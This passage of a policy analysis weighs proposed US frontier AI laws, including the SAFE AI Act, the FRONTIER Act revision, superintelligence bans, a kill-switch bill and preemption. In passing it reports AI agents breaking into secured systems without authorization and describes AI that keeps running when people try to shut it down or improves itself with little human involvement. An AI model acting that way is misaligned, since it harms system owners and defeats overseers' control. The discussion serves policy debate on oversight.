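NIST has no enforcement power, but Congress could require frontier developers to follow its standards and have another agency enforce them. Some NIST standards are already mandatory. A statute requires federal agencies to use its encryption standards, and many defence contractors are required by contract to follow its rules on protecting sensitive information.

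Cato warns that this could produce an "FDA for AI". It makes a good point about the effect on NIST. Companies cooperate with NIST partly because they can ignore the resulting standards. If a standard could keep their models off the market, they would have a reason to lobby for a weak one and withhold unfavourable data. Congress could limit the problem by having NIST design the tests and another body set the result a model must achieve.

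Cato also fears that officials would abuse a pre-release check. The June suspension of Anthropic's models makes this fear reasonable, but officials acted then without a published standard. Publishing one in advance would make unequal treatment easier to spot and challenge in court.

### The SAFE AI Act outline

On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models. The sponsors are still asking experts for comments and have not introduced a bill.

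The sponsors described their aims in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used, and that the bill would have outsiders check the work.

This would put the burden on the developer before release, but how heavy that burden is depends on what the developer has to show. If a company only has to show that it ran its tests and followed its framework, it could still launch a model that did badly on those tests. If it has to show that its safeguards are adequate, bad results could delay the launch. The sponsors' announcement does not specify whether the outside check must be finished before release, who would choose the checker, or whether the checker could block the model.

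If the words "wide use" reach the final text, they could also exclude limited releases and internal use. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Starting small is often sensible, but an agent can break into a stranger's computer even if it has few customers, and the summer's agents did so when they had none. The bill would need to cover both limited releases and internal use to prevent such cases.

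Developers that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and the government would have "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. "Serious" might include harm well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe, so an expected attack on one small water utility could be enough. The sponsors promise due process, but their announcement does not specify which official would hold this power or whether a judge would have to agree first.

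The federal rules would be a floor, so states could adopt stronger ones. Maloy's support is notable because the White House helped defeat a frontier AI bill in Utah, her own state. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after a White House office wrote that the administration was "categorically opposed" to it.

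Mark Warner has used the name SAFE AI Act for a different proposal, part of a wider AI framework from July. According to Crowell & Moring, it would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models, and would ban software designed to bypass AI safety controls. The ban would need an exception for researchers such as the Amazon team that found the weakness in Fable 5, or it would discourage the people most likely to report such problems. Warner's September bill, which would create an AI Safety Board, is separate.

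### Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act

Also on 19 November, Trahan published a summary of her changes to the FRONTIER Act. The best-known change would make the federal standards a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a limit on state law. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, developers would also have to report more about safety incidents. New disclosure and audit rules would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement.

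These requirements address a weakness in rules that apply at release. A company can use a model to help build its successor entirely in-house, so outsiders may not learn of a dangerous change until the successor is ready for customers, if it ever is. The July version already called for quarterly summaries from large developers of the risks from internal use. The revision would give the government more detail about the riskiest kind of use and add an outside check.

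"Little human involvement" will be hard to define. An engineer might approve every change an AI system proposes to a training run without understanding most of them. Congress could require companies to record which changes a person reviewed and for how long, but a company could meet that rule with hasty reviews. An auditor would also have to test whether the staff could explain the changes.

The reported requirements would produce information but give no one new power to stop the work. If an auditor found that staff no longer understood how their next model was being built, the government might still have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk before it could intervene.

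Obernolte has not signed on to the revision, and Trahan may go ahead without him. When they introduced the original bill in July, he said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In their summary, the lawmakers promised uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state ones. A floor would keep part of that patchwork, which may explain his hesitation.

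If Congress does not pass the original bill by 3 January, it will lapse, and Obernolte will be in the minority when the new House convenes. Trahan will not need his vote in the House, but she would still need Republican support in the Senate and the president's signature. Obernolte, a Republican and a computer engineer, could help with both as a co-author.

### Bans, shutdown orders and charters

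Some members want to forbid the most dangerous models altogether. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence as well as pausing advanced development until a new agency exists. Crowell & Moring list some of the abilities that define superintelligence in the bill:

- speeding up AI research and development
- getting into secured systems without authorization
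- continuing to operate when a person tries to shut the system down

The ban's scope depends on whether it applies to systems with any one of these abilities or only to systems with all of them. If one is enough, the ban could cover existing models, since OpenAI's agents got into secured systems without authorization in July. If a system must have all of them, a developer could avoid the ban by making sure its model lacked one.

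Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored that bill, also plans a Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Company employees who deployed unauthorized systems or disabled technical safeguards could face criminal penalties. Because developers often disable safeguards for tests, the bill would need to protect authorized testing in a secure environment.

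Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, co-sponsored by Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas (Kyler, 2026), would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It is stronger than Kennedy's bill, which left that decision to the company. Crowell & Moring describe a power to act when a system causes a catastrophic incident, but Kyler's *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* describes orders against models that threaten catastrophic harm. If the power begins only after a catastrophe, it could limit the damage but would come too late for the first victims.

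Lieu's bill would also conflict with the FRONTIER Act as introduced, which reserves this kind of emergency power for the Commerce Department. Congress would have to choose one department or explain how the two should share the power.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed the clearest form of approval before release. Under her National AI Charter Act, companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company would also need a charter to operate, renewed every ten years. A new authority would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, while larger ones would need Congress's approval.

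The proposed charter is stricter than the bank charters it is modelled on, because Congress would vote on each large AI company, while even the largest national banks get their charters from a regulator. These votes would invite lobbying and political revenge, and the public would learn little from them about whether a particular model was safe. The testing requirement could work without the votes. Jayapal's proposal is a framework and does not yet define "AI company".

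*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies sort models into hazard levels, with stricter safeguards required for more dangerous models. The government already does this for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Auditors could check for these safeguards more easily than they could judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. Independent examiners would also work inside the companies. But the agencies would have only six months to publish the levels, and they would face the same shortage of reliable tests as everyone else.

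### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November Dario Amodei outlined legislation that went well beyond the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October. Under his proposal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), developers would have to assess risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe. The October draft would only have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent danger.

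He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. A developer that needed 120 days to build each generation with the help of the last could produce about three generations a year. A 60-day wait would reduce that to about two, and a 90-day wait to about 1.7. The reduction would be smaller if the developer kept working with its older model during the wait.

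A waiting period improves safety only if someone uses the time to test the model. It would work best if testers got full access on the first day and someone could extend the wait after a bad result. Otherwise, a company could still release the model after 90 days of bad test results.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company that slows down alone gives its rivals an advantage, so it has a commercial reason to want a rule that slows them too. The rule may still be a good one, but Congress should check whether the thresholds suit Anthropic. Casar answered Amodei by renewing his call for a ban. Amodei opposes a ban or a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

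### One national rule or a federal floor

The technology industry is mainly asking for one set of rules across the country. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a conference on 1 December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective", and that the question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports Schruers's example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. Schruers also warned that states might define AI products differently and that small firms might leave states where compliance was too hard.

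The argument about small firms has little force for frontier safety laws, because hardly any small firm can afford to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A stronger argument is that a developer usually releases one model nationwide, so if California requires a safeguard that changes how the model is trained, people in Texas get the changed model too, although they had no vote in California. Cato similarly warns that the most demanding state would set the national standard in practice.

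CCIA's financial estimate adds little to this argument. Its chief economist estimated in 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. If state laws did not slow adoption, more than 90% of the saving would disappear. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, whereas the FRONTIER Act would displace only a few rules for the largest developers.

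At the same conference, Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, defended the states as places to try out different rules. He opposed broad preemption but accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. States would then have less reason to go further, and companies would get much of the consistency they want.

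Under a federal floor, somebody has to decide which state laws are "more protective", a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises about Trahan's revision. A state law might require developers to report incidents within 24 hours, sooner than the federal law does, but cover fewer kinds of incident. A company that didn't want to comply could ask a court to strike the state law down, and the case might take years.

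Federal medical privacy rules offer a partial answer. They leave stricter state laws in force and define "more stringent" with a list of comparisons, such as whether a state gives patients greater access to their own records. Trahan could include a similar list and have courts compare each requirement separately. In most cases a developer could obey both the federal and state laws, for example by sending every report within 24 hours.

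The floor may be the hardest part of her bill for Trump to sign, because a national law that left states free to go further would give him little of what he has asked for. His administration has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the Utah letter shows how strongly it objects to state frontier laws. But the letter does not prove that he would veto the same duties in a federal law, and Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reports that he told the New York Times after the election that he was "open to working" with Democrats on good ideas.

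If Congress does nothing, however, state laws stay in force and more may follow. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Companies that want a single national rule therefore have more reason to accept strict federal duties in exchange for one. Democrats could offer to block stricter state laws only once the federal duties take effect, only on the subjects they cover, and only while they remain in force. Trump would get a national standard, and states would keep their protections until federal ones replaced them.
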